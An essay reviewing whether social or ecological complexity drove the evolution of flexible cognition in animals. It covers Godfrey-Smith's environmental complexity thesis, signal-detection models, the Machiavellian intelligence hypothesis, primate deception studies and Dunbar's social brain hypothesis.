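# Social versus ecological complexity as the main driver of flexible cognition

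## Flexible cognition and the kinds of complexity said to produce it

Flexible cognition is the capacity to gather information and choose among many responses to fit the situation. Animals differ greatly in how much of it they have. Some species of jellyfish cannot detect predators at all, so their only protection is constant, such as swimming briskly whether or not anything is hunting them. Fruit flies can use what they have learned to choose where to look for food. In *Drosophila rely on learning while foraging under semi-natural conditions*, Zrelec, Zini and colleagues (2013) let flies learn which of two food odours, apple or orange, went with a good taste and which with a foul one, then tested them in a large greenhouse with odour traps. Flies that had experienced good apple food and bad orange food were more likely to head for the smell of apple than flies with the opposite experience.

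Biologists and philosophers have disputed for decades why some lineages evolved much more flexible cognition than others. According to the social intelligence hypothesis, the main cause of advanced cognition was the difficulty of living among rivals, allies, mates and relatives. According to the ecological intelligence hypothesis, it was the difficulty of finding, extracting and remembering food. On a third view, thought is above all a defence against deceivers who corrupt the signs an animal relies on. All three views share the premise that variety in an animal's surroundings made cognition worth having, but they differ on which kind of variety mattered most.

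### The environmental complexity thesis

The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (1996) gave that general claim its best-known form in *Naturalism and teleology*, the opening chapter of his book *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature*: "The function of cognition is to enable the agent to deal with environmental complexity." An environment is complex in this sense when it has many different states, and the variety that matters to an animal is the kind that makes different actions best at different times. A trait's function here is the effect that explains, through natural selection, why animals have the trait.

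As the neuroscientist Anil Seth pointed out (Seth, in *Agent-Based Modelling and the Environmental Complexity Thesis*), this makes environmental complexity necessary for cognition but not sufficient. Many animals live in changeable places and never track the changes. A poisonous animal, for example, has a defence against predators whether or not it knows one is near.

Godfrey-Smith set two conditions for cognition to be useful. Things that matter to the animal's well-being but that it cannot sense directly must vary, or it would have no need to be flexible. These things must also have a fairly stable link to what it can sense, or it could not tell which situation it was in. *Adaptive plasticity* (Godfrey-Smith, 1996), a later chapter of the same book, asked when an animal should act on an imperfect cue and when it should ignore the cue and always do the same thing. That chapter considered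 only the harm from wrong decisions. The next, *The signal detection model* (1996), added the burden of having the mechanisms that flexibility requires, so a cue has to be good enough for the benefit of using it to outweigh that burden.

A small example has all of this in it. Suppose food lies in patch A with probability 0.6 and otherwise in patch B, and a meal is worth 1. An animal that always goes to A earns 0.6 on average. Another animal follows a smell that indicates the right patch 80% of the time, and spends 0.1 on the sense organs and nervous tissue this takes. It earns 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, so the flexible animal wins. Now let A hold food 90% of the time. The fixed habit earns 0.9, the smell still earns 0.7, and the animal does best to ignore it. If $p$ is the probability that food is in the likelier patch, $q$ the accuracy of the cue and $c$ its cost, following the cue pays when

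$$q - c > p$$

In the second world, the smell would not help the animal choose even if using it took no effort. When the smell indicates B there, the chance that food is in B is only 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%, so A is still the better bet. In the first world, the same smell raises the chance for B to about 73%, which is enough to make B the better choice. A cue can therefore be informative without ever changing what the animal should do.

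Experiments give some support to the role of reliability. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) built a simple model of when a tendency to learn one thing more readily than another should evolve, and tested it on populations of fruit flies. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), her university's news service, that they manipulated how reliable odours and colours were in the populations' experimental worlds. Some populations evolved to learn better about odour than about colour, and others the reverse, as the model predicted. This is good evidence that selection can adapt learning to whichever cues are reliable. However, the experiment involved only one insect in the laboratory, and it tested how selection favours one kind of learning over another, not how learning first evolves.

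### Unequal errors and poor sensors

The two patches differ only in how often they hold food, but in nature the payoffs usually differ too. A cue to a rare state can then be worth using if the payoff in that state is large enough. If A has food 90% of the time but a meal in B is worth nine times as much, always choosing either patch earns 0.9, while following the smell earns 1.34 after costs.

*Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024) builds a general model around this point. It defines complexity as the benefit of acting correctly in the less important state, weighted by how often that state occurs, divided by the same quantity for the more important state. When the ratio is near 1, both kinds of mistake matter about equally. When it is near 0, only one kind matters, and always acting the same way works well enough. The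 ratio is 0.67 in the first patch world, 0.11 in the second, and 1 in the one with the rich patch B.

Their running case is a jellyfish that flees when a touch cue exceeds some threshold. It competes against a jellyfish that ignores information and always defends itself. The awkward thing about the origin of cue use is that the first sensors to appear by mutation are probably bad ones, and Turner and colleagues' answer is that bias can make up for a bad sensor. Take the payoffs they use to illustrate the model: a predator is present a quarter of the time, fleeing from it is worth 40 and missing it 0, staying put in safety is worth 7 and needless flight 0.33. Give the jellyfish a weak sensor, one that raises the average cue by only 1.3 standard deviations when a predator is there, at a cost of 1.3. The sums come out like this:

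| Strategy | Misses a predator that is present | Flees when none is present | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always flee, no sensor | 0% | 100% | 10.25 |
| Weak sensor, threshold halfway | 26% | 26% | 10.08 |
| Same sensor, lower threshold | 11% | 48% | 10.49 |

With the neutral threshold, the weak sensor is worse than no sensor. With a threshold biased towards fleeing, the same sensor beats the blanket defence, even though the jellyfish now makes more errors overall (about 39% of the time against 26%), because most of them are the less harmful kind. Turner and colleagues conclude that unreliable sensors may have held back the origin of cognition less than earlier theory supposed. A bias in the wrong direction can prevent even a decent sensor from ever being beneficial.

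Whether an environment is complex therefore depends on the animal as well as its surroundings, because payoffs differ between species. The model is also simplified, since its jellyfish do not learn and its predator does nothing to conceal itself. Turner and colleagues mention that in nature cues often come from other animals, which may evolve to obscure or clarify the cues.

### Own species or not, adapting or not

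The psychologist Robin Dunbar, whose version of the social intelligence hypothesis ties brain size to the number of relationships an animal can manage, reviewed Godfrey-Smith's book for Times Higher Education. His main complaint was that it gave far too little attention to the social world, whose problems he thought vastly harder than those of environmental complexity. But other members of the group are part of an animal's environment. They vary, they matter to the animal, and it has to read them through imperfect signs, so social complexity is one kind of environmental complexity on Godfrey-Smith's definition. *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses of cognitive evolution* (Hooper, Brett and Thornton, 2022) makes much the same point about the social and ecological hypotheses. Both rest on the idea that animals gather information to reduce uncertainty,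 and social animals solve their foraging problems in the company of others.

If the underlying driver is the same, it takes some care to say what the two camps disagree about. Two questions are often conflated: whether the complexity comes from members of the animal's own species, and whether its source adapts to what the animal does.

| Source of complexity | Own species? | Adapts to the animal's behaviour? |
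|---|---|---|
| Fruit, terrain, seasons | No | No |
| Predators and prey | No | Yes |
| Group members | Yes | Yes, for harm or for help |

Fruit is a clear example of a source of complexity that does not adapt to the forager. A tree does not hide its crop when a monkey learns the route to it, and plants evolve far too slowly to matter to one forager. Predators and prey are usually classed as ecological too, but they do respond, either by learning within their lifetimes or by evolving over generations. For instance, some caterpillars have evolved to look like snakes, so chickens have to work out whether they are looking at food or a snake. Group members also respond, and the response need not be hostile. Some social paper wasps can recognise their nestmates by face, and Turner and colleagues note that the nestmates have evolved distinctive faces, which makes them easier to recognise.

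In the two-patch example, an adapting source can change the numbers that were held constant. If the food is prey, and the prey learn that a hunter always comes to A, they will drift towards B until food is equally likely in either patch. The fixed habit then earns 0.5 instead of 0.6, so flexibility becomes more valuable. A rival that gains by sending the animal to the wrong patch will push the cue's accuracy down from 80%. Since using the cue lowers the return by 0.1, it stops beating the 0.6 habit once its accuracy falls to 70%. An ally that gains by informing the animal will make the cue more accurate. An adapting source can therefore raise the value of flexible behaviour or degrade the information that flexible behaviour needs, depending on whose interests are at stake.

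*Selection shapes diverse animal minds* (Leadbeater and Thornton, 2025), the introduction to a journal issue on animal minds, describes work by Hahn and colleagues on how animals that use cognition to cope with uncertain relationships change their behaviour, and thereby change the social environment that selects on them and on others. Leadbeater and Thornton reject a strict division between social and ecological intelligence, which seems right for wild animals, since most face both kinds of challenge at once. The two questions in the table still matter, however. If group-living species were found to be more flexible than solitary ones, the reason could be something special about relationships, or it could be that any opponent or partner that adapts, perhaps including clever prey, would have had the same effect.

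### Three readings of "main driver"

People who agree about all of this can still misunderstand one another, because "the main driver of flexible cognition" has at least three meanings. It may mean whatever started flexible behaviour, whatever increased it once it existed, or whatever explains why some lineages now have much more of it than others.

The evidence suggests that flexible cognition began long ago, in fairly simple animals. In *Towers and Trees in Cognitive Evolution*, Godfrey-Smith (2018) surveyed which animals can learn in which ways. Classical conditioning, learning that one event predicts another, occurs nearly everywhere among animals with a left and a right side. The nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can do it with 302 neurons. If it evolved only once in that group, Godfrey-Smith estimates that it is around 600 million years old. Instrumental learning, in which an animal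 repeats actions that led to good results and drops those that led to bad ones, is less consistently found. Some molluscs show it and others apparently do not. He thinks it probably evolved several times, but acknowledges that it may be unreported in some animals only because nobody has run the right experiment. Little of this learning seems to be a product of social complexity. Leadbeater and Thornton note that the worm learns the odours associated with temporary blooms of bacteria, its main food.

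Researchers disagree about whether environmental complexity of any kind explains how cognition began. Pamela Lyon, in *Environmental complexity, adaptability and bacterial cognition* (2017), applied Godfrey-Smith's thesis to bacteria. Fred Keijzer and Argyris Arnellos instead asked whether the need to coordinate a large moving body might explain how animals sense and act better than a complex environment does. In his reply, *Complexity revisited* (2017), Godfrey-Smith still saw value in the thesis but conceded that he had been wrong to make it one side of a general dispute between explanations based on an organism's environment and those based on the organism itself.

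In Turner and colleagues' model, cue use evolves most easily where both kinds of error matter, but once it exists, investment in better sensors depends on the combined losses from the two errors, so a single severe danger can increase it. Whether greater danger increases or eliminates cognition depends on how good a population's sensors already are. If predators become deadlier, a population with good sensors gains from improving them further, while a population with poor sensors does better to stop using cues and defend itself all the time.

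Differences between lineages are a separate matter, since a factor that every species in a group shares cannot explain how those species differ. Some earlier studies had linked long-term pair bonds to larger brains in birds, but Hooper and colleagues had to leave this variable out of their study of crows, jays and their relatives because almost every species in their sample forms such bonds. Pair bonding might still have been important in making these birds clever, but comparing them with one another could not reveal it. Someone who credits social causes with the growth of primates' brains and someone who credits ecological causes with the first animals' ability to learn may both be right.

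### The evidence, and why brain size is only a proxy

Researchers can't observe the origin or growth of cognition directly, so they study it indirectly. Some test wild individuals of a single species on a cognitive task and check whether the better performers survive longer or raise more young. Leadbeater and Thornton report a review by Madden and colleagues in which 70% of such studies found no effect. This counts somewhat against the view that selection on cognition is strong and visible, but doesn't refute it. Hunger may improve an animal's score regardless of its ability, samples are often small, and the drawbacks of a capacity can cancel its benefits. Selection today may also differ from the selection that produced the capacity.

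Studies of development compare animals of one species that grow up under different conditions, such as larger and smaller groups. A difference in adult performance shows that the condition can shape cognition within a lifetime, but not whether it selected for cognition over generations. Formal models can address selection, but they cannot establish what happened. Turner and colleagues use a model to show that a biased jellyfish with a poor sensor could displace its rivals, but not that one ever did. Experimental evolution, as carried out by Dunlap and Stephens, partly closes the gap between what could evolve and what does, for animals that breed fast enough.

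Most of the debate, however, has run on comparisons across species, with brain size standing in for cognition. The basic tool is phylogenetic regression. Imagine twenty species of crow that inherited large brains and group living from one ancestor, and twenty species of dove that inherited small brains and solitary habits from another. An ordinary regression treats these as forty independent cases in favour of social life, when history may have run the experiment only once. A phylogenetic regression fits an equation such as

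$$\log(\text{brain}) = a + b\,\log(\text{body}) + c\,X + e$$

where $X$ is the factor of interest, say group size or breadth of diet, and it lets the unexplained part $e$ be more alike in species that share more of their evolutionary history. A parameter called lambda, which the researcher usually estimates from the data, sets how strongly kinship counts: at 0 it makes no difference, and at 1 the resemblance between species follows their shared history in full. Hooper and colleagues got values between about 0.6 and 0.95 for their birds, so kinship mattered a good deal. The coefficient $c$ then gives the association between the factor and brain size among animals of equal body size.

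Phylogenetic comparison accounts for shared descent but leaves other choices to the analyst. Hooper and colleagues fitted several reasonable models to data on up to 59 species in the crow family. When they measured environmental variation by temperature, it had no detectable effect on brain size, and year-round residents had larger brains than nomadic species. When they used a broader climate measure, available for 46 species, environmental variation was linked to larger brains and movement no longer had a detectable effect. When they also counted partly migratory species as residents, the climate effect lost its statistical significance too. The researchers reasonably caution that the estimated effects barely changed, and that much of the change in results came from crossing the conventional significance threshold in a small sample. Still, many published studies use samples of this size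 and report whether their results cross that threshold.

The measurements are also less reliable than they look. Of 1,473 bird species, 1,057 had a brain size in more than one dataset. The brain sizes of 159 other species fell between the smallest and largest figures for the maroon-bellied parakeet. One dataset listed a fairywren's weight as 0.98 grams, while others listed 9.8.

Researchers also differ over whether to use relative or absolute brain size. Relative brain size compares an animal's brain with what one would expect for its body. The usual argument for it is that big bodies need more nervous tissue just to sense and move; elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans. Human brains are about seven times the size expected of a mammal with our body size, and three times that expected of a primate. However, *The evolution of quantitative sensitivity* reports strong links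 between absolute brain size and both self-control and a combined score of general cognitive ability, perhaps because larger brains have to reorganise into more specialised parts, which relative size does not capture. According to *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition*, the relative brain sizes of capuchin monkeys and gorillas do not match their cognitive abilities. Relative brain size can also change because body size does. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, cite evidence that changes in carnivores' brain size lag behind changes in body size over evolutionary time, so a lineage that shrinks can have a relatively large brain for a while even though its brain has not grown.

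Brain size is still informative. Birds and primates with relatively large brains use tools and invent new behaviours more often in the wild, according to *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*. But complex behaviour need not come from a complex mechanism. Seth borrows an example from Herbert Simon, in which an ant on a beach turns right when there is sand to its left and left when there is sand to its right. The ant follows one rule, and its path looks intricate because the beach is. A larger brain need not mean more flexibility either, because much of the brain does work that few people would call cognition, as Healy points out in *Adding the neuro to cognition*. *Heliconius* butterflies have greatly enlarged mushroom bodies, the part of the insect brain most involved in learning. They also have better long-term visual memory than their relatives, probably because they find their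 way between distant pollen plants by sight. But they are no better than their relatives at learning about smells, Leadbeater and Thornton report.

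## Machiavellian intelligence: outwitting members of one's own group

The primatologist Alison Jolly proposed a social explanation of primate intelligence in 1966, after watching lemurs in Madagascar. Lemurs were much worse than monkeys at handling and learning about objects, yet some lived in groups rather like those of monkeys. Jolly inferred that complicated social life came before cleverness with objects and shaped the kind of intelligence primates evolved. Ten years later the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey noted that apes solve hard problems in the laboratory, although surviving in the wild seemed to him to demand little of them. He suggested that the hard problems in an ape's life came from dealing with other apes, and compared social life to chess, where the opponent is also planning. He argued that if outwitting others brought more offspring, intellectual ability would keep rising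 from generation to generation.

Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten brought this work together in their 1988 book *Machiavellian Intelligence*, which gave the idea its name. The Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis is the version of the social intelligence hypothesis that stresses manipulation, deception and shifting alliances within the group. In a passage quoted in The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli*, the primatologist Frans de Waal objected that the label leaves out reconciliation and reciprocal exchange, which also take a great deal of intelligence.

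### The argument, premise by premise

The argument has four premises:

1. Members of a group compete for the same limited goods, such as food, mates and rank.
2. Skill, and not only strength, decides some of these contests, and the winners leave more offspring.
3. Group members respond to one another's tactics, so a trick loses its value as others copy it or learn to see through it.
4. The skill is partly heritable, and the brain tissue behind it costs less than the extra offspring are worth.

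By the second and fourth premises, if an animal is born slightly more cunning than its rivals, its descendants spread. Once every animal has the extra cunning, it brings no advantage, but an animal without it does worse than its ancestors did. The next small gain then spreads in the same way. Selection for cunning therefore reinforces itself, unlike selection for finding fruit, because fruit does not adapt to the forager. This is much of the hypothesis's appeal. According to *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner*, few ideas can account for how fast human brains, cognition and life histories changed together.

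Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is harder to establish because it requires both long breeding records and tests of skill. Hahn, Hooper and colleagues (2025), in *Pair-bond strength is consistent and related to partner responsiveness*, had both kinds of data for wild jackdaws, which form long-term pairs. They played the sound of a strange male to incubating females while their partners were away, then measured how much each male changed his behaviour towards his mate when he returned. Males in stronger pairs responded more, which fits the idea that social attentiveness helps to maintain a bond. But strongly bonded pairs did not raise more or better-quality young. Because the study tested sensitivity to a partner, this result counts more against the broad claim that social skill improves breeding success than against the narrower claim about cunning. Still, the second premise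 needs this kind of evidence, and here it was mostly negative.

### Deception in the wild

The best-known evidence on cunning itself concerns tactical deception. Byrne and Whiten used this term for cases where an animal uses an act from its normal repertoire in a way that another is likely to misread, to the actor's advantage. *Deception as a Derived Function of Language* describes a chimpanzee that heard an aggressive challenger coming up behind him. He worked his lips and face until his fear grin had gone, and only then turned round.

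Byrne and Whiten surveyed experts on many primate species and gathered every record of deception they could. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Corp compared species and found that the volume of the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain, predicted how often a species deceived, after allowing for how much time observers had spent on it. Neither group size nor the size of the rest of the brain had a significant effect. Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004) gives the sample as 18 species. In *Monkeying around* (2004), a press release from his university, St Andrews, Byrne explained that a deceiver has to learn fast while taking account of many individuals, their kinship and their past dealings, and he thought the neocortex made this possible.

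A later analysis suggests a different explanation. In *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, McNally and Jackson (2013) updated the deception records and added a score for cooperativeness. A species got one point each for forming coalitions, sharing food and helping to care for others' young. Across 24 species, they fitted a phylogenetic regression of log deception rate on this score, neocortex ratio (the size of the neocortex relative to the rest of the brain) and research effort.

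| Predictor | Free-ranging animals only | Captive animals included |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperativeness, per point | 0.96 (standard error 0.34) | 0.72 (0.23) |
| Neocortex ratio | 0.83 (0.63) | −0.04 (0.43) |

Cooperativeness had a clear effect in both datasets. Neocortex ratio had no clear effect in either, although its standard error in the free-ranging data is large enough to allow a sizeable one. The two studies used different samples and different brain measures, so the second does not refute the first, but it makes the link between neocortex and deception look fragile. McNally and Jackson also warn that the records are almost all anecdotes. An observer who expects apes to be devious may see more deviousness in them, and adjusting for hours of observation does not correct for that. I would not rely much on either regression, but the records do show that some primates mislead one another,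 which is enough initial support for the third premise.

### What a chimpanzee knows about its rival

In experiments published in 2000 and 2001, Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello studied how primates respond to rivals. In the first series, a dominant and a subordinate chimpanzee competed for two pieces of food. Dominants took nearly everything they could see and reach, but subordinates often got food when one piece lay where only they could see it. They could have done this just by watching where the dominant went and going somewhere else, so in some trials the experimenters gave the subordinate a small head start, which made it choose before the dominant moved. Subordinates still favoured the piece their rival could not see.

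The 2001 experiments tested whether subordinates took account of what a dominant rival had seen earlier. The experimenters hid food on the subordinate's side of two barriers while the subordinate watched both the hiding and the dominant. Subordinates went for the food more when the dominant had not seen it hidden, or when someone had moved it while the dominant was not looking. They also went for it more when a dominant that had seen the hiding was replaced by one that had not. In a third experiment, the dominant had seen only one of two pieces being hidden, and subordinates did not choose consistently between them. Hare and his colleagues attributed this to the changed form of the competition.

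These results may not show that chimpanzees think about minds. *Spontaneous Innovation for Future Deception in a Male Chimpanzee* points out that an animal can learn from experience how others behave in various circumstances, including when they are facing a particular way, without any notion that they see or know things. A subordinate could follow a rule such as "avoid food that a dominant was facing when it was put down". This rule would also account for the results with swapped dominants if the subordinate applied it to each rival separately.

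The usual reply is that one idea, that rivals see and remember things, explains how the subordinate behaves with the hidden food, the head start and the swap. An animal that only read behaviour would need a separate rule for each, and a chance to have learned it. I find this persuasive but not decisive, because experimenters can only vary what the subordinate is able to observe, so a sceptic can always come up with a rule that fits the results.

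The outcome of this dispute matters less to the Machiavellian hypothesis than one might expect, because a chimpanzee that predicts its rival correctly gets the food either way. The hypothesis depends on better prediction continuing to require more cognition. If a few learned rules were enough to deal with any rival, competition within the group would soon stop favoring greater intelligence.

### A model of runaway cunning

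Verbal arguments like these don't establish whether the race would escalate, or how fast. Gavrilets and Vose (2006), in *The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence*, built a simulation to test this. Its population has 50 to 150 animals, and genes control two traits: learning ability, and cerebral capacity, which is roughly how many tactics a brain can hold. Both start at zero. Occasionally a male invents a tactic for competing with other males. Each tactic has a strength and a complexity, and stronger tactics tend to be more complex. Males learn tactics from one another, and do so faster if their learning ability is high, if the tactic is simple, if many others use it, and if their brains still have room.

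A male's total $m$ is the summed strength of the tactics he knows. When male $i$ meets male $j$, he wins with probability

$$p(i,j) = \frac{e^{\gamma (m_i - m_j)}}{1 + e^{\gamma (m_i - m_j)}}$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much an advantage in tactics counts. Only the difference matters, so tactics that both males know cancel out.

A numerical example illustrates the ratchet. Suppose $\gamma = 0.5$, and a male who wins every contest has ten mates' worth of reproduction while an average male has one. A male who knows four more tactics of average strength than each of his rivals leads by 2 units, so he wins 73% of his contests and gets about 3.5 mates. Once every male has learned the same four tactics, they give no advantage, and each male is back to winning half his contests and having one mate. But males still need the tactics, because one who has not learned them now wins 27% of his contests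 and gets about 0.13 mates.

But the brain these traits require also reduces survival. In the model, an animal with both traits at their maximum is 22% less likely to survive to adulthood than one with both at zero.

In the simulations, almost nothing happened for thousands of generations. Learning ability is useless without the capacity to store tactics, that capacity is useless without learning ability, and either trait alone is harmful. A lineage has to keep one of them by luck until a mutation supplies the other, and then there must be a tactic available to learn. With realistic settings, this took about 5,000 to 25,000 generations. Gavrilets and Vose call the next phase the cognitive explosion. Animals with both traits learned tactics and won mates, the number of tactics in circulation rose, and the additional tactics favored still greater learning ability and capacity. Both traits reached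 substantial levels within another 5,000 to 10,000 generations.

Learning ability stopped rising at a middling level, about a third of its maximum in one typical setting, where lower survival offset any further gain in mates. With so many tactics around, even a mediocre learner picked up plenty. Capacity climbed close to the ceiling that the modellers had built in, so the simulation gives little indication of where it would have stopped without one. How far both traits rose also depended on how much the most successful males could gain. Average capacity was 57 out of a possible 64 when these males could have 20 mates' worth of reproduction, and 47.5 when they could have 5.

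The model shows that the Machiavellian argument is coherent and could work fast by evolutionary standards, but it supports the role of cunning less than it first appears to. The tactics in circulation became simpler during the explosion because simple ones spread faster between males, so brains grew to hold more tricks rather than cleverer ones. No tactic counters another, and males never learn to detect a trick, so the third premise enters only through copying. The equations also don't require the tactics to be social. *Runaway brain-culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* uses the model to illustrate that almost any skill would work, provided it is mentally demanding, animals learn it faithfully from each other and it brings more offspring. Toolmaking could qualify. On that reading, the simulation supports social learning as a driver at least as much as social rivalry.

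### Cooperation as the prize

De Waal's complaint was that the Machiavellian label neglects cooperation, and McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, made cooperation the source of the selection. Their animals were small neural networks that played repeated games against one another. Each network received both players' payoffs from the previous round and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. It could gain or lose nodes by mutation, up to ten for computing and ten for memory, and every node reduced its fitness. The researchers used the number of nodes as their measure of intelligence. Populations of 50 played one of two games for 50,000 generations:

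| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 each | 5 each |
| Both defect | 2 each | 1 each |
| Defector against a cooperator | 7 | 8 |
| Cooperator against a defector | 1 | 2 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is always better. In the snowdrift game, cooperating is better if the other player defects, so some cooperation survives even without repetition.

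A network with no nodes can only always cooperate or always defect. Networks with nodes evolved strategies similar to tit-for-tat (copying the other player's last move), though often more patient, and some strategies that cooperated at first and then defected. Selection for extra nodes was strongest as cooperation rose from the level expected in a single round. At that point, players could gain from cooperating but also had a good chance of being exploited, so it was useful to distinguish cooperators from exploiters. In the snowdrift game, selection for intelligence also grew stronger as the responsive strategies became more common. McNally and colleagues describe this as a Machiavellian arms race, in which the presence of complex strategies creates selection for other complex strategies that can outwit them.

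The race did not continue indefinitely here either. Once nearly everyone was cooperating, networks that always cooperated did just as well without the penalty for extra nodes, and they spread. That made the population easy to exploit, so defectors or other less cooperative strategies invaded, and the cycle could start again. In Gavrilets and Vose's model a male gains only at other males' expense, while here the gains come from working together and animals need intelligence to avoid being cheated. I think the second model is closer to how monkeys and apes live, since members of a coalition cooperate with each other to compete against others. But its animals choose between only two actions, and the number of nodes measures their potential for complex behaviour, not how well they behave.

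### Why the race is rare

If competition to outwit group members reinforces itself, most social species should be highly intelligent by now, but they are not. Gavrilets and Vose say they do not aim to explain why a cognitive explosion happened only in the human lineage. The waiting times before an explosion in their model make this harder to explain, because many social lineages have existed for far longer than 25,000 generations.

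Part of the answer is that the premises fail in many species. Without social learning, a species has no pool of tactics that would make a larger brain worthwhile. Brains also need a lot of energy. The human brain is about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of resting energy. A species that can't find the extra food can't evolve a larger brain, however useful it would be, so ecology may determine which lineages can enter a social arms race. Relatedness could matter too. McNally and colleagues suggest that in groups of close kin, such as ant colonies, unconditional cooperation takes over and no individual needs to keep track of cheats. Their simulations did not vary relatedness, so this is a conjecture, but it fits the fact that some of the most cooperative animals have very small brains.

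Deception can also destroy the conditions that make it pay. McNally and Jackson show how with a model of three strategies. Conditional cooperators help those who help, honest defectors never help, and tactical deceivers never help but pay a cost $d$ to hide it. Helping costs the helper $c$ and gives the partner $b$. Cooperators mistakenly help a fraction $s$ of the time even when facing an open defector, and deception fools them with probability $q$. A lone deceiver among cooperators does better than they do if

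$$b(q + s - qs) - d > b - c$$

With $b = 1.5$, $c = 0.5$, $s = 0.2$ and $q = 0.8$, cooperators earn 1 each and the deceiver earns $1.26 - d$, so deception spreads if $d$, the payoff lost by pretending, is less than 0.26. But once deceivers have replaced the cooperators, there is nobody left to fool, and open defectors take over because they don't lose $d$. If deception works only half the time, it can't spread. Deceivers and cooperators coexist in this model only if deception becomes less effective as it becomes more common, for instance because cooperators get better at spotting it.

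That is consistent with what biologists see in nature. Moser, Buckner and colleagues (2023), in *Aggressive Mimicry and the Evolution of the Human Cognitive Niche*, note that deception is rarer than honest communication, and that opposing selective forces keep most signals within a species honest. A race in cunning seems to last only under fairly narrow conditions: there must be enough cooperation to be worth exploiting, deceivers must not drive that cooperation out, and victims must be able to improve.

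### Despotic and tolerant macaques

Another test compares species that differ in how fiercely they compete. Macaques suit it well because they live in similarly organised groups but range from despotic to tolerant. *Tolerant macaque species are less impulsive and reactive* describes the four grades into which primatologists divide this range. Rhesus macaques have steep hierarchies and severe aggression, while Barbary macaques have flatter hierarchies, friendlier contact and more coalitions. If competition drives social cognition, rhesus macaques should do better on tests of it.

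Schwob, Bettle and colleagues (2025), in *Tolerant and despotic macaques show divergent temperament but similar theory of mind*, tested 60 male rhesus and 40 male Barbary macaques living in large outdoor groups on three tasks with a human demonstrator. In one, she looked up or down, and the monkeys looked up on 37.5% of trials when she looked up and 14% when she looked down. In another, she watched a piece of fruit go into one of two boxes and then reached into one of them. Monkeys looked for 4.0 seconds on average when she reached into the empty box and 2.9 seconds when she reached into the one holding the fruit, as if they expected her to act on what she had seen. The third task tested whether they expected her to keep reaching for the same object after it changed places, and the effect was weaker. The trial-by-trial analysis did not find that the species responded differently in any of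 the tasks.

The only overall difference was that 35% of Barbary macaques, the tolerant species, passed all three tasks, compared with 12% of rhesus macaques. But a monkey passed a task if its responses merely leaned in the expected direction, so a monkey responding at random would pass all three about one time in eight. Scores on the three tasks were also uncorrelated. I would treat the difference as weak evidence at most.

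A lack of time to diverge does not plausibly explain the similarity. The macaque genus diversified over 6 to 8 million years, according to *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*. Even if the two species separated only a million years ago, they would have had 100,000 generations to diverge, assuming ten years per generation. The runaway described by Gavrilets and Vose takes 10,000 to 20,000 generations.

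Schwob and colleagues suggest that both ways of life reward the same skills. A rhesus macaque could use its knowledge of what others have seen to beat them to food, and a Barbary macaque could use the same knowledge to tell who wants grooming. The study's tasks were also neutral, with nothing to win from the demonstrator, so they may have missed a difference that appears only under competition. This is plausible because Hare and Tomasello reported in 2004 that chimpanzees did better on competitive than on cooperative versions of cognitive tasks.

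Another explanation, which I find at least as likely, is that despotism is a poor measure of Machiavellian competition. In a steep hierarchy, rank settles many disputes before skill matters, which corresponds to a low $\gamma$ in Gavrilets and Vose's model. In a flatter hierarchy with more coalitions, skill can affect more contests, even though the animals fight less. If so, the hypothesis never clearly predicted that rhesus macaques would do better, and a fair test would have to measure how often skill changes who wins.

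## The social brain hypothesis and the primate data

Robin Dunbar's social brain hypothesis holds that brain size, especially neocortex size, limits how many relationships an animal can manage. It concerns group size, which observers can count in the wild, whereas how often cunning decides a contest is hard to measure. On this account, keeping track of relationships would be demanding even in a group where no animal ever cheated.

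Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, argue that a large brain helps primates keep their groups together, whereas the Machiavellian account holds that it helps individuals outmanoeuvre others. In their view, primates live in groups largely as a defence against predators. But a bigger group strips a fruit tree sooner and has to travel further each day, and its members differ in size, rank and reproductive state, so they want to feed and rest at different times. Monkeys and apes counter these pressures by grooming one another, breaking up fights and taking sides in disputes, which requires them to know one another as individuals.

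Group size may understate how much an animal needs to know about its companions. In a group of 10, an animal has 9 relationships of its own, but the group contains 45 pairs. In a group of 50, it has 49 relationships and the group contains 1,225 pairs. The amount to track grows in proportion to group size if an animal needs to know only its own relationships, but roughly with the square of group size if it also needs to know who will support whom. *Reflecting on Dunbar's numbers* lists the time available for interaction and the motivation to socialise as limits alongside cognitive capacity, so a species might live in small groups for reasons that have little to do with its brain.

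### Where the number 150 comes from

Dunbar published his main evidence in 1992, in a paper called *Neocortex size as a constraint on group size in primates*. His sample was 38 genera, according to the list of earlier studies in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* (Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues, 2022). He compared the average group size of each, $N$, with its neocortex ratio, $C$. The line he fitted was

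$$\log_{10} N = 0.093 + 3.389\,\log_{10} C$$

This equation predicts groups of about 13 for a primate whose neocortex is twice the size of the rest of its brain, and about 51 for one whose neocortex is three times the size. The human ratio is about 4.1, which has a logarithm of 0.613. The logarithm of the predicted human group size is therefore 0.093 + 3.389 × 0.613 = 2.170, which gives a group of about 148. Rounded up to 150, this is "Dunbar's number", the supposed limit on how many stable relationships a person can keep up. The Swedish tax authority reorganised its offices to stay within this limit.

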